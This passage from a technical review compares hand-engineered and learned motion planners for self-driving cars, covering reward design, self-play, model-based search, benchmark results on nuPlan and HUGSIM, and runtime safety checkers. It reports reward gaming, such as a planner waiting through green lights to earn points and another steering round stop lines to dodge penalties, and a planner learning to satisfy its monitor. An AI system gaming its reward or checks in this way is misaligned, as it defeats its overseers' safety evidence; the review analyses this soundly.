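where progress is the percentage of the route covered in that step. If the car covers 0.2% of its route, it earns 0.2 points. If it was speeding and the penalty factor for that is, say, 0.5, it earns 0.1. A collision ends the run and costs another point, so the car also loses everything it could have earned on the rest of the route.

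Jaeger and colleagues wanted a simple reward formula because a more detailed one had led some versions of an earlier planner, Roach, to wait through green lights. Roach earned separate rewards for the right speed, position and heading. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car kept earning points. Lights in that simulator are red for much longer than they are green, so a car that waited through the green could collect more points at the next red. CaRL's formula awards at most 100 points, all for covering the route, so waiting at a green light earns nothing.

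Developers can also train a planner by having it drive among copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which copies of one network control up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on each map. Each copy has its own randomly chosen reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying lights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. No copy receives the others' weights or destinations. Most simulated driving is uneventful, so training discards up to 80% of it and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine and uses no human driving data.

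Training a planner against copies of itself may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded traffic and traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

A reviewer can read a planner's reward formula and still not know how the planner will behave. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their formula deducts points when a vehicle crosses a stop line at a red light, but each stop line on their map covers only the lane entering the junction. The planner sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line without losing points. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. A careful reviewer might have noticed the gap by comparing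 the formula with the map. But Sisask and colleagues believe GIGAFLOW used almost the same rule, and its planner ran very few red lights, so the same gap does not always lead to the same behaviour.

The simulated world also limits what the planner can learn. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that GIGAFLOW's maps contain no construction zones or clusters of crashed vehicles, and their own simulator adds both. Planners that learn only among copies of themselves may also develop habits that human drivers do not expect, which *SPACeR* (2025) calls one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to training on 100 maps cut at-fault collisions with IDM traffic from 28.9% of runs to 16.8%. Adding three hours cut them only to 21.8%, while training on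 10,000 maps with no human data cut them to 3.2%.

Most of these planners receive a list of objects and a map instead of camera images, largely because training on images takes more compute. *OPTED* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of steps, and that the simulator has to render images at every step if the model uses cameras.

GIGAFLOW's network is about as hard to read as a planner can be, because it outputs one action at a time, with no trajectory and no search. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked a road 156 metres ahead, the car took a different route, but its output contained no plan that an engineer could have read in advance. They had to study the network by experiment, removing road users one at a time and measuring how much the choice of action changed. This shows which road users influenced the decision, but not how. They also mapped dangerous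 positions, such as directly in front of a moving car, but these maps came from a separate network that estimates future reward, not from the one that drives.

### Planning with a learned model

Some learned planners do compare alternatives before acting. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* writes conventional trajectory planning as an optimization problem: find the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost, given a function f that computes the car's next state from its current state and control. In a hand-engineered planner, people write both f and the cost. A learned model-based planner keeps the search but replaces f, and often the cost too, with trained networks. It scores a sequence of H actions as

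    score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V

Each r is the reward the model predicts for one step. V is a learned estimate of the total reward after the last step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the van, the planner might run the model forward once for pulling out now and once for waiting, then take the first action of whichever sequence scores higher. It repeats this a fraction of a second later with new sensor data.

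The best-known early example is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. One network compresses the current position into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward, so MuZero can look ahead without written rules. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and which actions are promising. A tree search uses all three networks to explore possible continuations, 800 times per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero then usually plays the move that the search tried most often.

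A car can turn its wheel to any angle, so its planner has no short list of moves to search. TD-MPC, published in 2022, instead draws several hundred action sequences at random, scores each one with its learned model, and draws new sequences close to the best ones. It repeats the scoring and redrawing a few times before it carries out the first action. Its successor, TD-MPC2, looks only three steps ahead by default and relies on V to score everything later.

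The Dreamer family uses its world model to generate imagined experience, typically about 15 steps at a time, and a separate policy network learns from it by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy acts directly. Think2Drive, a driving planner that Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt as a comparison for CaRL, uses the third version of Dreamer. Although such a planner has a world model, it doesn't compare candidates while it drives, so it leaves no record of rejected alternatives.

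Imagined experience is also limited to what the model has learned to simulate. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained one agent solely against a fixed opponent. The agent then beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent that had also trained through self-play. The researchers had hoped that random variation in the imagined games would prepare the first agent for unfamiliar opponents, but it did not.

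Researchers have recently applied these ideas to cars and robots that work from camera images. WoTE (2025) proposes a set of driving trajectories, predicts a bird's-eye view of the street for each one, and scores the results with a trained reward model. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) moves a robot arm toward a goal shown in a picture. A model trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence of arm movements, and the system picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. Other world models do not choose movements; Waymo's, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data for simulation.

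### How a search exploits errors in its model

Searching with a learned model favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate trajectories are all truly worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average. With 10,000 candidates, it will be nearly 14. Searching more candidates therefore makes the planner overestimate its chosen trajectory by more. A real model's errors are largest for actions that are rare in the training data, such as squeezing between the van and an oncoming cyclist, and the search will find that gap if the model wrongly predicts that the car will fit.

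A common remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, as PETS did in 2018. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and often disagree where data are scarce. Suppose five models score overtaking at 9, 9, 2, 8 and 2, and all five score waiting at 5. Overtaking averages 6, so a planner that uses the average overtakes. The planner can instead subtract a penalty for disagreement. The standard deviation of the overtaking scores is about 3.3, and subtracting it leaves 2.7, which is below the 5 for waiting, so the car waits. But because the models are trained on the same recordings, all five may confidently make the same wrong prediction about something the recordings don't include, such as a bicycle towing a trailer.

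Looking only a few steps ahead also helps, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction and errors build up, much as they do in imitation learning. But with a shorter lookahead, V has to account for more of the future, and V is a trained estimate with its own errors. Developers can also collect new data by letting the planner act. If it tries a gap that turns out to be too narrow, the next round of training includes the correction. For vehicles meant for public roads, they would want to do this in simulation or with a safety check on the planner's actions.

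### Checking predictions against what happened

If the planner's predictions are in terms people understand, its logs are worth a lot. Here is an invented record for the van:

| Candidate | Predicted closest distance to cyclist | Predicted progress in six seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 2.5 m | 15 m | 3.1 |
| Wait, then pull out | 2.4 m | 25 m | 4.8 |
| Pull out now | 1.8 m | 45 m | 6.4 |

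The car pulls out, and the cyclist passes 0.6 metres away. An engineer can see from the log that the prediction was wrong by 1.2 metres and that the planner chose the highest-scoring option for that prediction, as intended. If the planner had predicted 0.6 metres and still pulled out, the fault would be in the reward. An engineer can't tell these two failures apart if the planner outputs only a trajectory.

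Engineers can also collect such comparisons over thousands of drives. They might find that the model overestimates the distance to cyclists at night, or they might require its error to stay below half a metre in 99% of cases and test whether it does. This lets them verify a component inside the planner without understanding the weights.

However, an engineer cannot tell from the log whether the predictions for the rejected candidates were right, because only the chosen action takes place. Waiting, for example, may have been much better than the model estimated. Replaying the scene in a simulator can help if the simulated cyclist reacts as a real one would. The log also doesn't record why the network predicted 1.8 metres. With PDM-Closed, an engineer could trace a bad forecast to the planner's constant-speed assumption and change it. With the learned network, the engineer can add data and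 retrain, but then has to check whether other predictions got worse.

Many learned models do not predict distances. MuZero and TD-MPC predict hidden states, which training does not require to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Engineers can read the predicted rewards and values in a log, but not what the model predicts will happen on the street. Dreamer's training includes reconstructing the sensor input, so engineers can turn its hidden states back into images. However, its policy uses the hidden state, which the image may misrepresent. The decoder might draw a plausible cyclist in the wrong place, or leave out one that the hidden state represents.

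### End-to-end driving models

Developers can train an end-to-end model by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. One such model, SimLingo, receives camera images, the car's speed and a navigation instruction. It outputs a path of evenly spaced points and, separately, how far along that path the car should be at each moment. Simple hand-written controllers turn these into steering, throttle and braking.

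Some end-to-end models produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD is trained on perception, prediction and planning together, so it also outputs detected objects and forecasts of their motion. If the car drives into a van and the log has no box around the van, perception failed. If the box is in the right place, as it was for the stationary car in Look's scene, the error probably occurred at a later stage.

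The boxes are weaker evidence than they would be in a modular system, because UniAD's planner works mainly from the network's internal features, and the boxes are another output computed from related features. A box can be correct even when the planner uses the features poorly, and the features can include details that the box omits, such as the van's hazard lights.

The robot planning survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists limited interpretability and a lack of safety guarantees among the weaknesses of networks that choose movements directly. It contrasts these networks with planners that use learning only to tune parameters, guide a search or forecast obstacles, while a conventional algorithm computes the movement.

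### Models that write out their reasoning

Vision-language-action models extend a model that processes images and text so that it also outputs driving actions. Some generate a short chain of reasoning first. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, is built on a vision-language model and generates text about the scene and the decision. For the van, the text might read: "The van is stopped with its hazard lights on and a cyclist is approaching, so wait, then pass on the left." A second component then generates the trajectory by diffusion, refining random noise step by step.

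NVIDIA built a dataset to train the model, pairing driving clips with written accounts that link each decision to its causes in the scene. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model for good reasoning and for trajectories that match the manoeuvre it has described. The use of a reward for matching suggests that the text and the trajectory do not always agree.

A reviewer can compare such a rationale with the camera images, to check that there was a cyclist, and with the trajectory, to check that the car waited. Both comparisons can expose errors that the trajectory alone would not reveal, but passing them does not show that the rationale is faithful to how the model made its decision. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo runs in the end-to-end half of its driving software, and a separate, safety-certified perception and planning system runs alongside it.

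## Driving tests that compare the two kinds of planner

Most public comparisons of hand-engineered and learned planners use nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator. The simulator recreates a moment from a recording, and the planner drives one of the cars for 15 seconds. Hand-engineered planners clearly won these tests in 2023. Learned planners have since come close, and researchers disagree about how much of the early lead was due to the test's design.

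### What nuPlan measures

The closed-loop score for one scenario, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues define it in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), is

    score = 100 × product of multipliers × weighted average of ratings

The four multipliers cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making some progress. Each is 1 if the car passes and 0 if it fails, though the collision and direction multipliers can also be 0.5. The ratings have weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort.

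Suppose the car passes the stopped van at a safe distance and a legal speed, earns 0.8 for progress and brakes uncomfortably. The weighted average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, so the score is 81. If the car also strays into the oncoming lane long enough to halve the direction multiplier, the score drops to 41. If it hits the van, the score is zero.

A planner's result is its average score over many scenarios. The most common set is Val14, which Dauner and colleagues assembled from 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as turns and stops at traffic lights.

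Closed-loop tests come in two versions. In the non-reactive version, the other cars replay their recorded movements even if the test car is in their way. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they brake for whatever is ahead of them in their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both versions.

nuPlan also has an open-loop test, in which the test car replays the human's driving and the planner only states what it would do. The score depends on how closely its eight-second trajectory matches the human's in position and heading.

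### Why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

Dauner and colleagues found that the planners best at matching the human driver were often the worst at driving:

| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-engineered | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-engineered | 42 | 92 |
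| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other road users. It still had the highest open-loop score, probably because the car's recorded motion already reflects the human driver's reactions to traffic. If the car is braking, it will probably keep braking. In closed loop, the planner drives the car, so it has no human reactions to rely on, and its small steering errors accumulate. In one example, PDM-Open left the road.

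By contrast, the open-loop test can penalise IDM even when it drives safely. In the same example, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely in it. The test counted the distance between the two lanes as error, although either lane would have been fine.

A change that makes driving worse can raise the open-loop score. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. The open-loop score can also change while the driving stays the same. PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's trajectory and uses a network to adjust only the points more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the closed-loop score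 fell to 58.

Open-loop collision rates can be just as misleading. On nuScenes, another set of recorded drives, Look compared one of his hand-written planners with the learned planner in UniAD. The hand-written planner collided less often (0.14% against 0.53%) when the collision check used the car's true outline, but more often (0.75% against 0.28%) under a coarser check that ignores the car's heading. Most of those extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was stationary.

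### The 2023 result and what followed

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues compared planners in closed-loop tests. Plain IDM, an equation from 2000, scored 77, PDM-Closed scored 92, and the best learned planner that they tested scored 72. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won that year's nuPlan competition against 24 other teams, and all the leading entries combined a learned component with hand-written correction or selection. Many earlier papers on learned planners justified their approach by saying that rules generalise poorly, usually without testing any rule-based planner.

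Learned planners have improved a lot since then. These are later results on Val14 with reactive traffic:

| Planner | How it chooses a movement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation, then hand-written scoring | 92.9 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-engineered | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 |
| Look's best planner on this test | Hand-engineered | 90.4 |
| Plan-R1 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.7 |
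| Flow Planner | Imitation | 83.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 |

The gap between PDM-Closed and CaRL is 1.5 points, the same as if about 17 of the 1,118 scenarios went from a good score to zero. The gap may be partly due to chance. A planner that scores zero in one scenario out of twenty and about 97 in the rest averages 92, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 1.5-point gap between two such planners is at most weak evidence that one is better.

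The planners that learn only by imitation still score about nine points below PDM-Closed, partly because of the controller that turns trajectories into steering and braking. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, which raised the score of its learned planner, LAD, from 78.4 to 82.5 without changing the planner. The standard controller lowers PDM-Closed's score less because PDM-Closed simulates how the controller will follow each proposed trajectory before choosing one. CaRL avoids the problem by outputting controls directly.

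GIGAFLOW, the planner that learned by driving among copies of itself, also beat earlier planners on nuPlan in its developers' tests. Its performance may be hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues trained planners in a similar way, but these did worse than GIGAFLOW on two other simulators, CARLA and Waymax, partly because the reward formula gave the car no reason to stop at stop signs.

On a CARLA benchmark, the hand-written planner PDM-Lite scored 73 and the learned planner CaRL scored 64. But Jaeger and colleagues explain that PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which type of dangerous situation is coming and how it is set up, then applies a rule written for that situation. No real car has this information, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of planner is better.

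### The dispute over benchmark bias

Critics of the nuPlan results make three main objections.

In the reactive version of the benchmark, the other cars follow IDM, which PDM-Closed also uses to generate its own proposals. Karnchanachari and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concede that this may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage. The non-reactive scores help show how large the advantage is, because none of the other cars follow IDM in that version. PDM-Closed scores 92.8 there and the Diffusion Planner 89.9, a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 9.3 points in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed is ahead in both versions, but the choice of traffic accounts for much of its lead over the Diffusion Planner in the reactive one.

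CaRL's results suggest a slightly different reading. It trails PDM-Closed by 1.5 points in both versions. Perhaps IDM traffic mainly handicaps imitation planners, which learned from human traffic and have never met cars that behave like this. (The non-reactive version has its own flaw: a car that drives more slowly than the human did may be hit from behind by a recording.)

Another objection is that PDM-Closed has an advantage because it scores its proposals with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own. Look's planners use their own cost functions, and the best of them on Val14 scores within two points of PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, so copying the formula is probably not the main reason that hand-engineered planners do well. However, Look tuned the weights against the official nuPlan score on 84 training scenarios, so his planners also benefited from nuPlan's formula.

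Learned planners can also benefit from being tuned to the test. Developers of reinforcement learning planners often write rewards that resemble the test's metric. Gong and colleagues raised their learned planner's score on Val14 from 73.9 to 85.4 by repeatedly correcting its mistakes, but they collected those mistakes on the same scenarios they used for the final score.

The last objection is that nuPlan supplies exact object positions and a detailed map. Every planner in the table above has this advantage, so it does not obviously favour either kind. But the tests do not show whether a planner that relies on precise geometry still works when an object's position is wrong by half a metre. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic position errors for one learned planner, and its score fell only from 67 to 64, but they did not report the same test for IDM.

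### Learned traffic in nuPlan-R

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first objection by replacing the IDM cars with cars controlled by a trained diffusion model. At a junction, an IDM car may drive straight into the path of a turning car, while the learned cars can move over, give way or change lanes. To save computation, the model controls only the cars that interact most with the test car, and the rest replay their recordings.

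Peng and colleagues tested planners on 261 randomly selected scenarios and on Test14-hard, a set of 272 difficult ones:

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
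| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The bottom row shows a replayed human trajectory, which helps check whether the simulated traffic is realistic. The replay cannot adapt, so it scores well only if the other cars behave much as they did in the recording. It scores badly among IDM cars and very well among learned ones, which is good evidence that IDM traffic had been distorting the results.

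On the random scenarios, the change shrinks PDM-Closed's lead over the Diffusion Planner from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard ones, PDM-Closed goes from leading to trailing by 8.4 points. It also becomes less balanced, earning at least half marks on every core measure in 47% of the hard scenarios, compared with 65% for the Diffusion Planner.

The hard result does not establish that hand-engineered planners are worse in general, for two reasons. First, the traffic in nuPlan-R and the Diffusion Planner are both diffusion models, so the benchmark could favor learned planners, though less strongly than the original bias favored hand-engineered ones. Second, Test14-hard consists of the scenarios on which PDM performed worst, as Tan, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), and any planner would look bad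 on scenarios selected this way.

Ghosh and colleagues tested what made those scenarios hard. PDM-Closed never changes lanes and chooses its route only once, at the start. They extended it into RAD, which searches the map again at every step and also considers neighbouring lanes. RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-hard with IDM traffic, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed and 70.8 for LAD. Many of the "hard" scenarios apparently required only a lane change. Peng and colleagues' comparison predates RAD, so it does not show how well a hand-engineered planner that can change lanes performs in learned traffic.

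### Unusual scenes in interPlan

The usual argument for learning is that engineers cannot write a rule for every rare situation, but training data also contains few examples of these situations. Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) report in *FlowDrive* that a million training samples from nuPlan might include 350,000 of a simple stationary scene and only one of a lane change behind another vehicle. They improved their learned planner by training it more often on unusual movements.

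In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan to test planners in situations that driving recordings seldom contain. They added these situations to nuPlan scenes by hand or with simple rules. According to *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), the situations include jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites, construction zones, obstacles to overtake, and lane changes in different densities of traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues found that the leading planners of the time generalised poorly to the modified scenes.

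In Ghosh and colleagues' later tests on interPlan, PDM-Closed scored 42, LAD 40 and the Diffusion Planner 25. RAD scored 72, and adding LAD's proposals to RAD's raised the score only to 74. On these scenes, rules worked far better than learned planners in rare situations, contrary to the usual argument.

The comparison somewhat favors rule-based planners. interPlan has no recordings of correct driving, so developers can train imitation planners only on ordinary nuPlan scenes, while engineers can write rules for the situations they know interPlan contains. Ghosh and colleagues wrote one for blocked roads. When RAD detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for entering the oncoming lane or leaving the drivable area. They developed the rule on separate interPlan scenes from the ones they reported, but they knew the types of situation in advance. RAD also draws some of its proposals from a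 library of recorded human trajectories. Its score shows that engineers can extend a rule-based planner to rare situations they have anticipated, but not how the planner would handle situations they haven't.

### Textbook planners on a learned model's perception

In Look's main experiment, all sixteen textbook planners worked from the output of UniAD's trained perception, which addresses the objection about perfect perception. Only the planner changed between runs, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

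The test ran on HUGSIM, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves through them. Most of its 436 scenarios include extra cars, which may be parked, oncoming, crossing or steering straight at the test car. A run ends at the first collision. The HD-Score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average rating for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort.

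UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best, which searches for a drivable path with hybrid A* and then optimises the trajectory, scored 41.8. The top score out of sixteen tends to overstate how good that planner is, but a second planner with a different path search scored 41.0, and Look did no tuning on HUGSIM.

The size of the gain depended on what the other cars did:

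| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the test car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

Stationary cars are the easiest case for a path search. The textbook planner hit the stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner hit it in 31. With oncoming cars, the textbook planner compares its own planned position at each moment with UniAD's forecast of the other car's position, and makes room or waits. This fails when the other car steers at the test car, because UniAD's forecasts do not include the turn. The outcome then depends on timing, and UniAD's planner has sometimes already passed the other car because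 it drives faster.

A planner can score points by driving slowly, so Look checked for this. The textbook planner does start more slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But caution alone does not explain its gain, which was largest (14.6 points) in scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds and smallest (4.0 points) where the textbook planner was much slower.

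The experiment also helps to show whether perception or planning caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so perception had provided enough information to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could have been the cause. Running the planners on the simulator's exact object positions would help to distinguish these causes, but Look did not do this.

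The result may not extend to current learned planners. UniAD dates from 2023, and WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, ahead of every textbook planner. WA-JEPA uses its own perception, so its higher score may come from better perception rather than better planning. It scored higher than the best textbook planner in the easier scenarios but lower in the second-hardest group (30.6 against 34.8). Some newer learned models have scored higher still, but on other versions of HUGSIM, where UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5.

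HUGSIM also does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may help planners that swing around obstacles. nuPlan does penalise it, and the textbook planner that came first on HUGSIM scored only 84.0 on nuPlan's Val14. The textbook planner that did best on nuPlan follows the centre line of the mapped route. Its closest counterpart on HUGSIM, which has to estimate that line from UniAD's perception, scored only 34.9.

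### What the scores say about safety

For everyday driving with good perception, these tests give no reason to reject a planner for being either hand-engineered or learned. The best planners of each kind score within a couple of points of each other on Val14, and the planners' ranking can change with the traffic, the controller or the scenes.

The tests are far too short to estimate how often a planner would have a serious accident. The 1,118 scenarios of Val14 add up to less than five hours of driving. Even if a planner completed all of them without a collision, the usual statistical rule would put the 95% upper limit on its collision rate at 3 in 1,118 scenarios, or about one collision every hour and a half. This calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of driving, although the benchmark's designers selected them by type.

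The scores also don't reflect how severe a crash is. A car that hits a van gets zero whether it was moving at walking pace or at 50 km/h. Nor does the average score show how often a planner crashes. A planner can score 92 by driving slightly imperfectly in every scenario, which might be acceptable on a road, or by crashing in 8% of scenarios and driving perfectly in the rest, which would never be acceptable.

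Certification depends on stated requirements, such as keeping half a metre from stationary objects, and an average score does not show whether a planner meets any of them. Certification also applies to a particular vehicle, with its own sensors and brakes, in defined conditions. nuPlan's recordings exclude night and heavy rain because these conditions would have degraded the automatic labelling. The Uber crash in Tempe happened in the dark and involved perception errors, and nuPlan has neither. HUGSIM does have perception errors, but it adds only cars to its scenes, not pedestrians like the one killed in Tempe.

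## Safety checks placed around a learned planner

A runtime checker between the planner and the controls can enforce a requirement such as keeping half a metre from a stationary van by rejecting any trajectory that passes closer. If the checker works, the car keeps its distance whatever the planner proposes. Most of the safety argument then concerns the checker and the fallback manoeuvre that replaces a rejected trajectory, and both can be much simpler than a planner that has to drive well.

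### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known way to place safety checks around a learned planner is the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller normally operates the machine, and a trusted monitor switches control between it and a simple, trusted backup. Waymo, Aurora and NVIDIA describe some kind of checking layer around their learned components.

The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still prevent an accident. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller could take over at that point and keep the machine within its limits from then on. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 15 m/s, and the trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The car travels 4.5 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 27 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second,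 the car covers another 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at about 28.5 metres from the van. At 25 metres, the state is no longer recoverable, because the car would hit the van even if the trusted controller took over immediately.

The unproven controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system on F-16 fighters that continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out. The system works without a model of how the pilot makes decisions, and a checker in a car can likewise work without access to the planner's weights.

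Placing safety checks around a planner is generally called runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checker does not get harder as the planner becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification after retraining the planner. But they also caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the planner itself.

### Splitting a safety requirement

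ISO 26262 lets engineers take account of a checker when they assign integrity levels. Suppose a car must not drive into stationary vehicles, and the hazard analysis gives this requirement level D, the most demanding. If the planner alone has to meet it, engineers must develop the planner to level D, and nobody has an accepted way to do that for a large network. They can instead split the requirement between the planner and a checker, which the standard calls decomposition. One permitted split assigns level D to the checker and QM ("quality management") to the planner. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that QM requires no safety management. Engineers can also split level D into C plus A, or B plus B, but the network then has to meet a safety level too.

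According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. The checker therefore needs a trustworthy way to detect the van, a fallback that stops the car, and authority over the brakes. A checker that only sends the planner a warning would not qualify. In the D-plus-QM split, engineers must develop all of the checker's required functions to level D. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends making the split as early as possible, which is sensible because the split affects which sensors and computers the car needs.

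ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes a similar arrangement. An aircraft may have separate monitors and recovery manoeuvres for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in one approach, engineers verify the monitors, recovery manoeuvres and switching logic extensively so that the aircraft can use a main controller that current certification standards could not accommodate. The recovery manoeuvres can conflict, since climbing away from the ground may take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. Engineers therefore have to decide which manoeuvre takes priority and verify that logic too.

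It is hard to make a checker independent of the planner. A shared power supply can disable both, which is why *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) calls for analysis of dependent failures as well as separation in the architecture, hardware or software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) ran neural networks and trusted software on one computer, separated by a hypervisor (software that keeps programs from interfering with each other), and tested the design on a small rover. A hypervisor can keep a software fault in the network from stopping the checker, but it does not help if the network and the checker rely on the same wrong list of objects.

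Training can also undermine the monitor's independence from the planner. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the safety argument becomes circular if developers use the same monitor to train the planner and to provide evidence that it is safe. The planner may have learned to satisfy the monitor's formula even when the formula is wrong.

Letting the planner try again after a rejection also raises the chance that an unsafe trajectory is accepted. Suppose a checker uses a statistical test that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe trajectories. If the planner submits ten unsafe trajectories and the errors are independent, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the error rate has to apply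 to the whole set of movements the checker would accept. If that set contains no unsafe movement, it does not matter which one the planner picks or how often it retries. If the planner also has no other route to the controls, and engineers have shown that the fallback is safe, the limit on the probability of a safety violation holds for any planner, including one designed to cause a crash.

### A minimum following distance

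Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules that a checker can enforce on any planner. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into distances that a computer can calculate.

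Suppose a car is following another at speed v, and the car ahead, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at a during that time, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b_min, the least braking it promises to apply, and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The car ahead stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The minimum gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

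    d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing stopping positions is enough because the follower brakes more gently than the car ahead. Once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

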